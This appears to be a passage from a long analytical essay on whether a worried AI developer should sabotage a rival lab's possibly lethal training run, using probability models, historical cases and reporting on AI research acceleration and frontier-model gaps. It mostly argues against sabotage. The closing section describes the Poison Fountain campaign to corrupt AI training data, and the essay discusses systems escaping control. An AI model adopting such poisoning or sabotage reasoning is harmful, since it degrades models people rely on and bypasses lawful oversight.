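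To slow down together, the labs would have to agree on what to measure. Computing power is the obvious thing to limit, since a large training run is hard to hide. Under SB 53, for example, a model counts as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. But according to LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to have crossed that threshold by late January 2026. An agreement that used the same threshold could leave out other leading labs, or let a lab keep accelerating by improving its algorithms. The labs would therefore also need to measure what models can do, which is harder to check from outside.

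### Whether these means are too slow

A developer who expects lab B to finish in three weeks cannot wait for Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that three AI bills were before Congress, including one to ban superintelligence, and that none had a timetable for a vote. Sayidali and colleagues point out that whistleblower laws in finance came only after the collapse of Enron and the crisis of 2008. After an AI catastrophe, there might be nobody left to pass such laws.

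Governments can sometimes move faster by using powers they already have. In June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls. It then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. This is evidence that officials can act against a leading lab without waiting for a new law, but it is weaker evidence that they could stop lab B, because restricting access to a finished model does not end a training run or prevent a system from escaping during one.

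The earlier figures can show how much slowness matters. Suppose the agency acts in time on a share *t* of the lethal projects it confirms. Since it confirms 90% of those that researchers report, it stops 0.9 × *t* of them. If sabotage would prevent the catastrophe in a share *s* of the same cases, sabotage stops more lethal projects only when

*s* > 0.9 × *t*.

An agency that was too late half the time would do better than sabotage that worked in 45% of cases or fewer. If the agency acted in time only once in twenty cases, sabotage would need to work in just 4.5% of cases to do better, though it would still involve 495 attacks on harmless projects. Nobody knows how often the agency would act in time or how often sabotage would work. Under present American law *t* is probably low, so the objection that the agency would be too slow is a serious one, and some lethal projects might go ahead that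 a successful attack would have stopped. But researchers can raise *t* lawfully by designing tests, advising officials and reporting early, while more than three weeks remain.

### Whether the companies control the process

The other charge is that companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In early August, the White House had declined to publish its framework for reviewing new models. Fortune quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules".

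Saunders, who favours lawful means, makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. In 2024 California was considering SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, which would have created a state body with expertise in frontier models. Anthropic argued that the body's mandate was too vague and got the body removed from the bill. Saunders concedes that it might have worked badly and could only have advised the attorney general, but he thinks Anthropic should have tried to improve it, because it could have represented the public in high-risk decisions. The governor later vetoed the whole bill.

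Federal law could weaken the existing protections too. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so employees in California could lose their protection unless Congress replaced it with something as good.

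Capture of this kind is a reason to choose carefully whom to tell. A company can influence one agency more easily than it can influence a state attorney general, several committees of Congress, the courts, foreign regulators and the press at once. OpenAI backed down on its exit agreements because the story reached people the company did not control. A developer who distrusts the White House accord can still help a state write better tests, or tell legislators which questions an auditor should have to answer.

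Company influence would also affect a decision to sabotage lab B. The developer works for lab B's competitor, may own shares in it, and has learned much of what they believe about AI from colleagues there. By the standard Saunders applies to high-risk decisions, that conflict of interest is a reason to let someone else judge lab B.

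## How often the judgement that a project is dangerous is wrong

Acting against lab B takes more than a belief that its next system would be lethal. Before wrecking any machines, the developer at lab A has to be right about five things:

1. Lab B will succeed in building the system.
2. The system will escape control and cause a catastrophe.
3. Nobody else, such as a regulator or lab B's own safety staff, will stop it first.
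4. The attack will prevent the catastrophe rather than move it to another lab.
5. Nothing milder would work as well.

Suppose the developer is 80% sure of each. If the five claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.8^5 ≈ 33%.

So a person who feels fairly sure at every step is probably wrong about the plan as a whole.

| Confidence in each claim | Chance that all five are true |
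|---|---|
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 87% | 50% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 98% | 90% |

Informed people disagree most about the second claim. If the developer gives it a 5% probability, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and keeps the other four at 80%, the probability that all five are true is about 2%.

The consequences of being wrong depend on which claim is false. If only the fifth is false, the attack saves everyone, but a phone call to an official would have done so too. If the first or second is false, the developer has destroyed harmless machines. And a one-in-three chance of preventing extinction could still look attractive to someone who multiplies it by eight billion lives. The calculation shows how much less confident the developer should be in the attack than in any one of the beliefs behind it, but for these reasons it doesn't settle what to do.

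### When the claims depend on one another

Multiplying the five figures is correct only if the truth of one claim tells us nothing about the others. Otherwise each probability has to assume that the earlier claims are true:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4),

where the vertical bar means "given". If each claim has an 80% chance on its own, the chance that all five are true can be as low as zero, which happens if a different claim fails in each fifth of the cases. It can be as high as 80%, if the claims always stand or fall together.

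All five claims are more likely to be true together if they share a cause. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the developer's general picture of AI is sound. If it is sound, each claim has a 95% chance of being true, and if it is unsound, each has only a 35% chance. Each claim still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true rises from 33% to 58%. However, the mistakes also come together, and a developer with an unsound picture will tend to find that each false belief supports the next.

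Other connections between the claims lower the figure. Labs hire from one another and read the same research, so if lab B is close to building a lethal system, other labs probably are too. The fourth claim is therefore less likely to be true if the first is. If the attack has only a 40% chance of working once the first three claims are true, the total falls to 16%. Somebody with authority is also more likely to step in if the danger is obvious.

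Splitting a prediction into steps can mislead in the opposite direction. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he had to clear six hurdles with roughly a 50% chance at each, but Trump won. A candidate who had cleared the first three hurdles was clearly stronger than Silver had assumed, so his chance at each remaining one was much better than 50%. Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple-stage fallacy". The developer's critics could make it too, by inventing extra steps or by forgetting that a system able to defeat lab B's safeguards might also defeat a regulator's. But the case for sabotage does need all five claims, because if any of them is false, the attack is harmful, futile or unnecessary.

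### The German atomic bomb

The Allies had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive. After invading Norway in 1940, Germany controlled the Vemork plant, the only large source of heavy water. German physicists wanted heavy water for a reactor, which could have made plutonium for a bomb.

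The Allies attacked this supply repeatedly. In November 1942 a British glider operation ended in crashes, and 41 men died in them or were killed by the Germans after being captured. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos destroyed the heavy-water equipment without killing anybody, but the plant was producing again within months. American bombers hit it that November and killed about twenty Norwegian civilians. The campaign ended in February 1944 when Haukelid sank the ferry, and most of the dead were again Norwegian civilians.

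By then Germany had long since stopped trying to build a bomb for use in the war. Early in 1942 its army concluded that fission research would not produce a weapon in time and handed most of the work to civilian scientists. In June Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb was years away, and Speer gave the physicists only modest support. The Allies could not be sure of this, although by early 1944 British intelligence officers doubted that Germany had any large programme.

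An American mission called Alsos confirmed this. It followed the advancing armies to find out what German scientists had done. In Strasbourg, in November 1944, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of a leading German physicist and concluded that Germany had no bomb. The following April the mission found an experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction, because it had too little uranium and heavy water. The attacks may therefore have prevented a working reactor, but a bomb would still have been years away.

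The saboteurs were right that Germany had started a project and that a bomb in Hitler's hands would be a disaster, but they were wrong to think the project was going to succeed. It is hard to blame them, given what they knew. Still, the episode shows that a reasonable fear of a capable rival can last two years after the rival has given up.

The fear of a German atomic bomb also helped to create the weapon. Rotblat began working on the bomb because of that fear, and he asked to leave Los Alamos late in 1944, after the British physicist James Chadwick told him that the Germans had abandoned theirs. He seems to have been the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. His colleagues had joined because of the same fear but stayed when it turned out to be mistaken, and the United States used the bomb against Japan.

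### The factory in Khartoum

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. American officials believed that the factory was helping to make the nerve agent VX and that Osama bin Laden had a financial interest in it. Their main physical evidence was that a laboratory had found EMPTA, a chemical from which VX can be made, in soil that a CIA agent had collected near the factory.

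Officials first said that the factory sold no medicines, but journalists and diplomats soon established that it had supplied a large share of the medicines used in Sudan. Salah Idris had bought the factory only months before the strike, apparently without the planners noticing. The US government froze his bank accounts, then released them in 1999 after he sued. A chemist working for Idris found no EMPTA in new samples from the site. President Clinton and his advisers kept defending the strike, but the 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

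The missiles killed one night watchman. Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador to Sudan at the time, later guessed that the loss of medicines had caused tens of thousands of deaths, though nobody has counted them.

The people who made this decision had legal authority, satellites and a large intelligence service, but they relied heavily on one soil sample. To prevent leaks, the planners told very few people about the strike beforehand, so few could question the evidence. They also never tried the milder option of asking to look inside. Sudan called for a United Nations investigation afterwards, and the United States opposed it. A developer planning sabotage would need the same secrecy but wouldn't have satellites or a laboratory.

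### The engineers who were right

The explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* is the best of these cases for the view that alarmed engineers should be readier to act. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues feared that the cold would make the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints too stiff to keep hot gas from escaping. The forecast was far colder than 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest launch so far, when the seals had been badly damaged.

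NASA officials objected strongly. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. There, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C). A seal in the right booster failed, the shuttle broke up after 73 seconds, and all seven people on board died.

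The evidence was stronger than the engineers made it look. They had shown NASA only the flights with seal damage, and because one of these was in warm weather, the damage seemed to have little to do with temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the flights without damage. It found that the seals had been damaged on all four launches below 66°F, but on only three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above.

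Boisjoly and his colleagues knew more about the boosters than the developer knows about lab B. They worked on the part in question, had records from two dozen flights, and were predicting only how one joint would behave on one cold morning. Even so, they could not tell exactly when the flaw would cause a fatal accident. Boisjoly had warned in a memo in July 1985 that a failed joint could cost lives, and five more shuttles then flew safely. NASA should have grounded the fleet until it had fixed the joint. But a saboteur who had read the memo and disabled the next shuttle would have stopped a flight that was going to land safely, and the crew of *Challenger* would probably still have died.

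Milder steps were also still possible that night. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval for launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected, and a telephone call to one of them might have been enough to stop the launch. The case is therefore a much stronger argument for going over a manager's head than for damaging a rocket.

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and several of the people involved later had to describe the decision under oath. Their testimony shows in unusual detail how intelligent people at a frontier lab gathered evidence for a drastic decision. The firing was not a unilateral intervention, because the board had the legal power to do it, and the board was not trying to stop a particular AI system.

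Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and board member, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to those directors, in a form that would disappear, because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to end the discussion. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records lawyers asking him in October 2025 where the evidence had come from.

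Most or all of the screenshots had come from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. She was also the source of a claim about why Altman had left an earlier job, which she had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check the claim with Lightcap or speak to several other people whose experiences he described. When the lawyers asked why, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." One section of the memo concerned whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo had to go through a safety review. Sutskever testified that he had thought he knew Altman's position on this, but later realised he knew it only second-hand.

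Suppose you think a charge is as likely to be true as false, and each independent witness multiplies the odds that it is true by four. After five witnesses the odds are 4^5, or 1,024 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%. If one person supplied all five stories, and their truth depends on whether that person is reliable, the probability may be little more than the 80% you would get from one witness. A reader can mistake a long memo full of one person's examples for evidence from many independent witnesses.

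None of this shows that the charges were false. Sutskever said he had not learned any facts that changed his view. Murati said in video testimony at a 2026 trial that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The board also had grounds of its own. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman had told the board that a safety committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, and the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. But the board's grounds were not wholly separate from the memo's. Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had strongly influenced the board, according to AIChief's *Mira Murati's deposition*.

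The directors' clearest mistake was in predicting the consequences of firing Altman. Sutskever had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly either way, but most of them threatened to leave. That weekend the board also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, which Sutskever opposed, and the talks soon ended. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, publicly supported Altman's return. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him had left the board.

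A law firm that OpenAI's new directors hired to review the affair found that the board had been entitled to remove Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. It also found that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer the concerns. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He testified that secondhand knowledge could be very useful, but as "an invitation for further investigation". What the developer has heard about lab B from former colleagues is also secondhand, and a board member can investigate further much more easily than a competitor can.

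### Why these cases do not give an error rate

People remember cases like these because something dramatic happened, so the fact that alarmed people were wrong in about half of them is a poor guide to how often warnings are wrong in general.

Suppose people ignore 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are correct. Disaster follows those 100, and historians record half of them. Nothing happens after the other 900, so historians record only one in a hundred of those. The books then contain 50 correct warnings and nine mistaken ones. A reader would think that about 85% of ignored warnings are right, when only 10% are.

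When somebody acts on a warning, the bias probably runs the other way, because mistakes are easier to see than successes. If the warning was mistaken, reporters can photograph the damage, such as the ruins of a medicine factory. If it was correct, the disaster never happens, and critics can say it never would have. Governments may also keep a successful operation secret. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so nobody can correct the count for them.

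The cases also involve different kinds of error. The Allies overestimated a rival's progress, American officials misidentified a building, and OpenAI's directors misjudged their own employees. Combining them would not give an error rate for an AI researcher's forecast about a machine that does not yet exist. There is no record for such forecasts, because no AI system has yet caused the kind of catastrophe the researcher fears, and no one has stopped a system that was about to cause one.

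What the developer can do instead is ask how good the evidence about one particular lab could be. One recent investigation gives some idea.

### What eleven weeks inside a lab could establish

In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This matters for loss of control because a lab whose systems help build their successors could move quickly from a manageable model to an unmanageable one. Chan and Huamani (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most of what the public knows about AI and its risks has come from AI companies themselves.

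METR had exceptional access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

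Much of the published case rests on a single index that combines many tests. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR's own team was not unanimous. Anthropic's staff could not settle the matter from their own experience either. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, although the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

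The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable justification if one fears a race, but it means Anthropic most wants to keep the evidence from people who work at rival labs.

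Members of Parliament have not yet obtained the full report either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for it in November. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

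Even METR did not see everything it would have needed to call a project dangerous. It studied records and interviewed staff, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. An outsider worried about the company's priorities would have wanted that figure. A faster pace of research mainly bears on the first claim in the developer's chain, that the project will succeed, rather than on whether the resulting system would escape control.

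In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed about a warning threshold for the acceleration of research, which it thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed. Anthropic had written publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure might be higher.

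Access to internal models made the picture more worrying. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that somebody who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The internal models made that hard to believe. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either. Mowshowitz thinks they should not have been surprised, because people inside the labs had been saying for some time that what they knew was alarming.

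Without access to a lab, an outsider's estimate can therefore be far off in either direction. In this case cautious outsiders had underestimated how fast the lab was moving, so the evidence doesn't show that worried outsiders exaggerate. Even a trained team with months of cooperation from the lab could only narrow one number to between 1.3 and 3. The developer has had no such cooperation from lab B, and has to judge whether lab B's safeguards will hold, which is harder to measure than its speed.

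### When alarm spreads through a group

If insiders know more, their fear ought to count as evidence. On resigning from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone this decade, and that senior staff admitted their fear in private but chose calmer words for the press. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two more of the company's researchers went public the same night. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, said in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, rejected the warning, saying it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop" (The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* quotes both).

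The software engineer Bryan Cantrill gave a more careful version of that complaint in an essay called "The contagion of fear", which Willison quotes at length. As a young man, Cantrill had made technical mistakes that caused needless panic among people who knew less than he did. He concluded that experts should be especially careful when raising an alarm, because the public cannot check what they say and so trusts them. Coxon, who is not an expert on infrastructure, biological weapons or extinction, had mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how either would come about. Cantrill asked on a podcast for a biologist to weigh in.

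Cantrill worried mainly about fear passing from experts to the public, but fear can spread inside a laboratory in much the same way. A machine-learning researcher who fears an engineered plague is usually relying on a colleague's judgement about biology, and that colleague may be relying on somebody else's.

Economists have a simple model of how this happens, called an information cascade. Suppose that lab B's project is in fact safe, and that each researcher at lab A privately forms an impression of it that has a 70% chance of being correct. They announce their opinions one after another, without giving reasons. Each takes the earlier opinions into account, and tosses a coin if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the earlier opinions favour neither side and the next two people both call the project dangerous, the person after them should agree even if their own impression was that it is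 safe, and so should everyone who follows. Each person is reasoning sensibly, but from this point on no new opinion adds any information.

With these numbers, the researchers end up agreeing on a false alarm about 25% of the time. One researcher judging alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a unanimous laboratory of several hundred people is hardly more reliable than one of its members. If eleven researchers wrote down their impressions before talking and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

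By the same model, if lab B's project is lethal, its staff also have a 25% chance of agreeing that it is safe. The computer scientist Cal Newport suspects something similar at the leading labs. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*, he guesses that they pursue risky autonomous agents because their leaders and many of their employees share a belief in salvation through technology. If he is right, we should be as suspicious when lab B's staff agree that their project is safe as when lab A's staff agree that it is dangerous.

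Real researchers do give each other reasons, and their agreement can be justified when each has examined different evidence. Some of what Coxon's colleagues knew came from internal results that outsiders couldn't see, and METR's findings about the speed of research suggest that they weren't just frightening one another. It would be a mistake to dismiss their fear just because they share it.

But their fears were about the future. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that Hubinger, who had publicly agreed with Coxon, regarded today's models as low risk but worried about future systems that might become far more capable by repeatedly improving themselves. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon did not think that Anthropic was cutting corners, and called it "far and away the most responsible player" in comparison with OpenAI. Coxon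 feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company into accepting greater risks.

A researcher could agree with all of this and still not know which training run, at which lab, would be lethal. The argument supports slowing the race, as Coxon wanted, but gives the developer little reason to single out lab B's next system. The developer would need evidence about lab B itself, and Cantrill's question would be a good way to test it. If the feared disaster involves a virus, a virologist with no connection to lab A should be able to say which step would be hardest and whether lab B's system could help with it. If it involves an escape from lab B's computers, a security engineer could do the same.

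## Whether stopping one project lowers the danger

Suppose the developer at lab A is right that lab B's next system would escape control. Wrecking that system would still save nobody if lab C finished a similar one a few weeks later. The likelihood of this depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work if one person, company or facility disappeared.

### Why the work would move elsewhere

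Building a frontier system takes chips, skilled researchers and good methods, and several organisations have all three. If lab B closed, competitors would hire its researchers, and its investors would look for another AI company. Other labs would already know many of its methods from published papers or its former employees. An attacker could destroy lab B's chips, but factories would keep making more, and lab C could buy the ones lab B had ordered.

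The forum essay *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* applies this argument to attacks on people. It predicts that violence would move talent and money to safer places without changing the overall course of AI development, which involves thousands of researchers across several continents. A commenter asked why the essay ignored data centres and chip factories. The objection is fair, because a company may recruit an engineer in weeks, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. But slow replacement matters only if labs cannot get the same chips or computing power from another supplier.

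There are many other developers. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had overtaken models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI on one widely used index. Kimi is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The newsletter Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, and described the open-weight field as far more crowded.

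### How far behind the others are

The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how soon others would catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it by finding the day a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

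A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, so the company itself was about 52 days behind.

The leading labs are closer still. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives scores on a related index for 23 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi 55, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's older Claude Fable 5.1 all scored 53. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 about seven weeks earlier, so OpenAI and Google seem to have been roughly seven weeks behind it.

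Other measures give different answers. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that the gap was nearly ten months for one leading model in December 2024 and has since been as short as 2.2 months.

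All these figures are for publicly available models. As Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Labs B and C could therefore both be much further ahead than they look.

### How much time the attack would buy

Let *M* be the number of months lab B needs to finish the dangerous system, and *G* the number of months by which the next lab trails it. The next lab then has *G* + *M* months of work left, measured at lab B's pace. If it works at *v* times that pace, destroying lab B's project delays the system by

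(*G* + *M*) / *v* − *M* months.

The table assumes that lab B was six months from finishing and cannot rebuild.

| Situation after the attack | Gap to the next lab | Next lab's pace compared with lab B's | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close competitor carries on | 1.7 months | The same | 1.7 months |
| Only labs three months behind remain | 3 months | The same | 3 months |
| Lab B's own AI had doubled its pace, and nobody else has such help | 3 months | Half | 12 months |
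| The next lab gains lab B's staff and investors | 3 months | 20% faster | 1.5 months |
| The next lab gains them and also cuts its safety testing | 3 months | 50% faster | None |
| Lab B was two years ahead of everyone | 24 months | The same | 24 months |

The first row is closest to the situation in October 2026. To reach the second row, an attacker would have to stop every lab less than three months behind, which means attacking several companies that would be on their guard after the first attack. The fifth row shows that an attack could gain nothing, and if the next lab sped up by more than half, the system would arrive earlier than it would have without the attack. Competitors who learn that someone is willing to destroy their work have a reason to hurry, much as they would if a lab planned a pivotal act.

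Lab B might also recover. If it had copies of its work and could rent other machines within a month, the attack would delay the danger by about a month, however far behind lab C was.

The delay would be large if lab B had a long lead or if every lab depended on one supplier that nobody could quickly replace. Suppose only one company could make a part that every advanced chip needs, and a replacement would take five years. Losing that company would hold back every lab, but mainly on later systems, and only if nobody found another way to build them. The labs would keep the chips they already had, so a system due in six months might still arrive on time.

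### What a few months are worth

Even a delay of weeks could save everyone if a law or a safety method were about to arrive. How much a delay helps therefore depends on how close the remedy is. Suppose the remedy is equally likely to arrive in any month, that the average wait for it is *W* months, and that it would protect everyone once it arrived. If it has not come by the time lab B would have finished, the chance that it comes during a delay of *D* months is

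1 − *e*^(−*D*/*W*),

where *e* is about 2.718.

| Average wait for the remedy | Delay of 1.7 months | Delay of 3 months | Delay of 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 39% | 98% |
| 5 years | 3% | 5% | 33% |
| 20 years | 1% | 1% | 10% |

Present conditions look more like the second or third row than the first. Governments have not agreed on a limit to AI development, and Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If the attack leaves everything else unchanged, a supporter of intervention can rightly answer that even a 3% chance of saving humanity is worth an enormous amount.

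But the attack might also slow lawmakers down. If lab B needed six months to finish and the attack gained three, lawmakers would have nine months instead of six. But if the attack made them work at less than two thirds of their earlier pace, they would get less done in nine months than they would have in six, and a law would be less likely to pass in time. A hostile public reaction could slow them that much, and so could the belief that the only frightening project had gone away.

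### Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor

The best-studied attempt to stop one dangerous project by force is Israel's attack on Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had started operating. According to USC Dornsife, the attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Israel had reason to fear Iraq's reactor. In 1975 Saddam Hussein publicly called its purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). In 1979 Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores at a French factory, but France continued with the project.

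Those who think the strike worked point out that Iraq had no bomb when it fought an American-led coalition in 1991. After that war, sanctions and inspections kept it from building one. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council, argued that Israel had gained "just enough of a delay to prevent [Saddam Hussein] from ever acquiring one". Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the war, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier, and Bill Clinton later called the strike "a really good thing".

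Reiter doubts that the reactor would have given Iraq a bomb. It was poorly suited to making plutonium, and soon after the attack the US Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed ten to thirty years to make enough for one weapon, even if it had evaded every inspection. Evasion would have been difficult because French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports, and international inspectors visited. France could also have cut off the fuel if it found that Iraq was cheating. If this is right, milder measures were already containing the danger before the strike.

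The main evidence that the strike backfired is what Iraq did next. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the strike forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, despite the programme's gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

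After the Osirak attack, Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to Reiter's figures, quoted in Hot Air's *The Osirak attack backfired and so will an attack on Iran* (2012). The Duelfer Report, an American inquiry into Iraq's weapons, found that losing the reactor and failing to replace it pushed Iraq into more secretive work on enriching uranium, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005).

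It is hard to say how much of this the strike caused. Reiter also reports that in December 1979 Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a weapon, so he might have expanded the programme anyway, and Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s. The two sides disagree more about what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor than about what happened. Pollack's argument depends on the reactor having been a quick route to a bomb, and the technical evidence for that is weak.

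Even if the strike did gain several years, those years mattered because Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and the war that followed interrupted the larger, covert programme. Israel did not cause that invasion, and without it the programme might have succeeded.

Osirak also shows that a project may continue in another form after losing a supplier it cannot replace. France never rebuilt the reactor, although Saudi Arabia offered to help pay for a new one, and Iraq found no substitute. Iraq then turned to a method of making bomb fuel that did not need the reactor. A lab that could no longer buy chips might similarly put more effort into algorithms that need fewer of them.

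### The Poison Fountain campaign

If stopping one lab only moves the work to another, an attacker might try to damage something all the labs share, such as training data. In January 2026, a campaign called Poison Fountain urged website owners to feed corrupted material to the programs that collect this data for AI companies, in the hope of making future models worse.

The technology news site The Register broke the story, and Futurism soon retold it. The Register's unnamed source said that the project's members worked for major American AI companies. If so, they are the kind of worried insiders this debate is usually about, but the claim rests on the source's word. Later evidence suggests that very few people did most of the work. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the project's discussion forum, found that the service's developer had written more than half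 of the posts.

The campaigners' website said that they agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and that they wanted to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" in response. They did not think regulation would be enough, because AI had already spread around the world, and the source told The Register that "what's left is weapons."

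This reasoning accepts the replaceability argument and draws the opposite conclusion from it. If no single lab matters, one should attack them all. An attack on shared data would indeed avoid the problem of the next lab, but it would have to slow everyone a great deal to gain much time. If every lab were two years from a dangerous system and bad data cut their pace by 5%, the delay would be

24 / 0.95 − 24 ≈ 1.3 months.

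Many technically minded readers were unimpressed. In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion that atomic128 started on the forum Hacker News, several replied that the big labs spend heavily on choosing and cleaning their data and would filter the material out. One thought the labs might even use it to improve their filters. Another suspected that the campaign would protect the largest companies from newcomers, presumably because the large companies had already gathered clean data. The most serious objection for anyone worried about safety was that the labs would carry on anyway and the models would become less stable and less safe. A person might also act on bad medical advice from a corrupted model.

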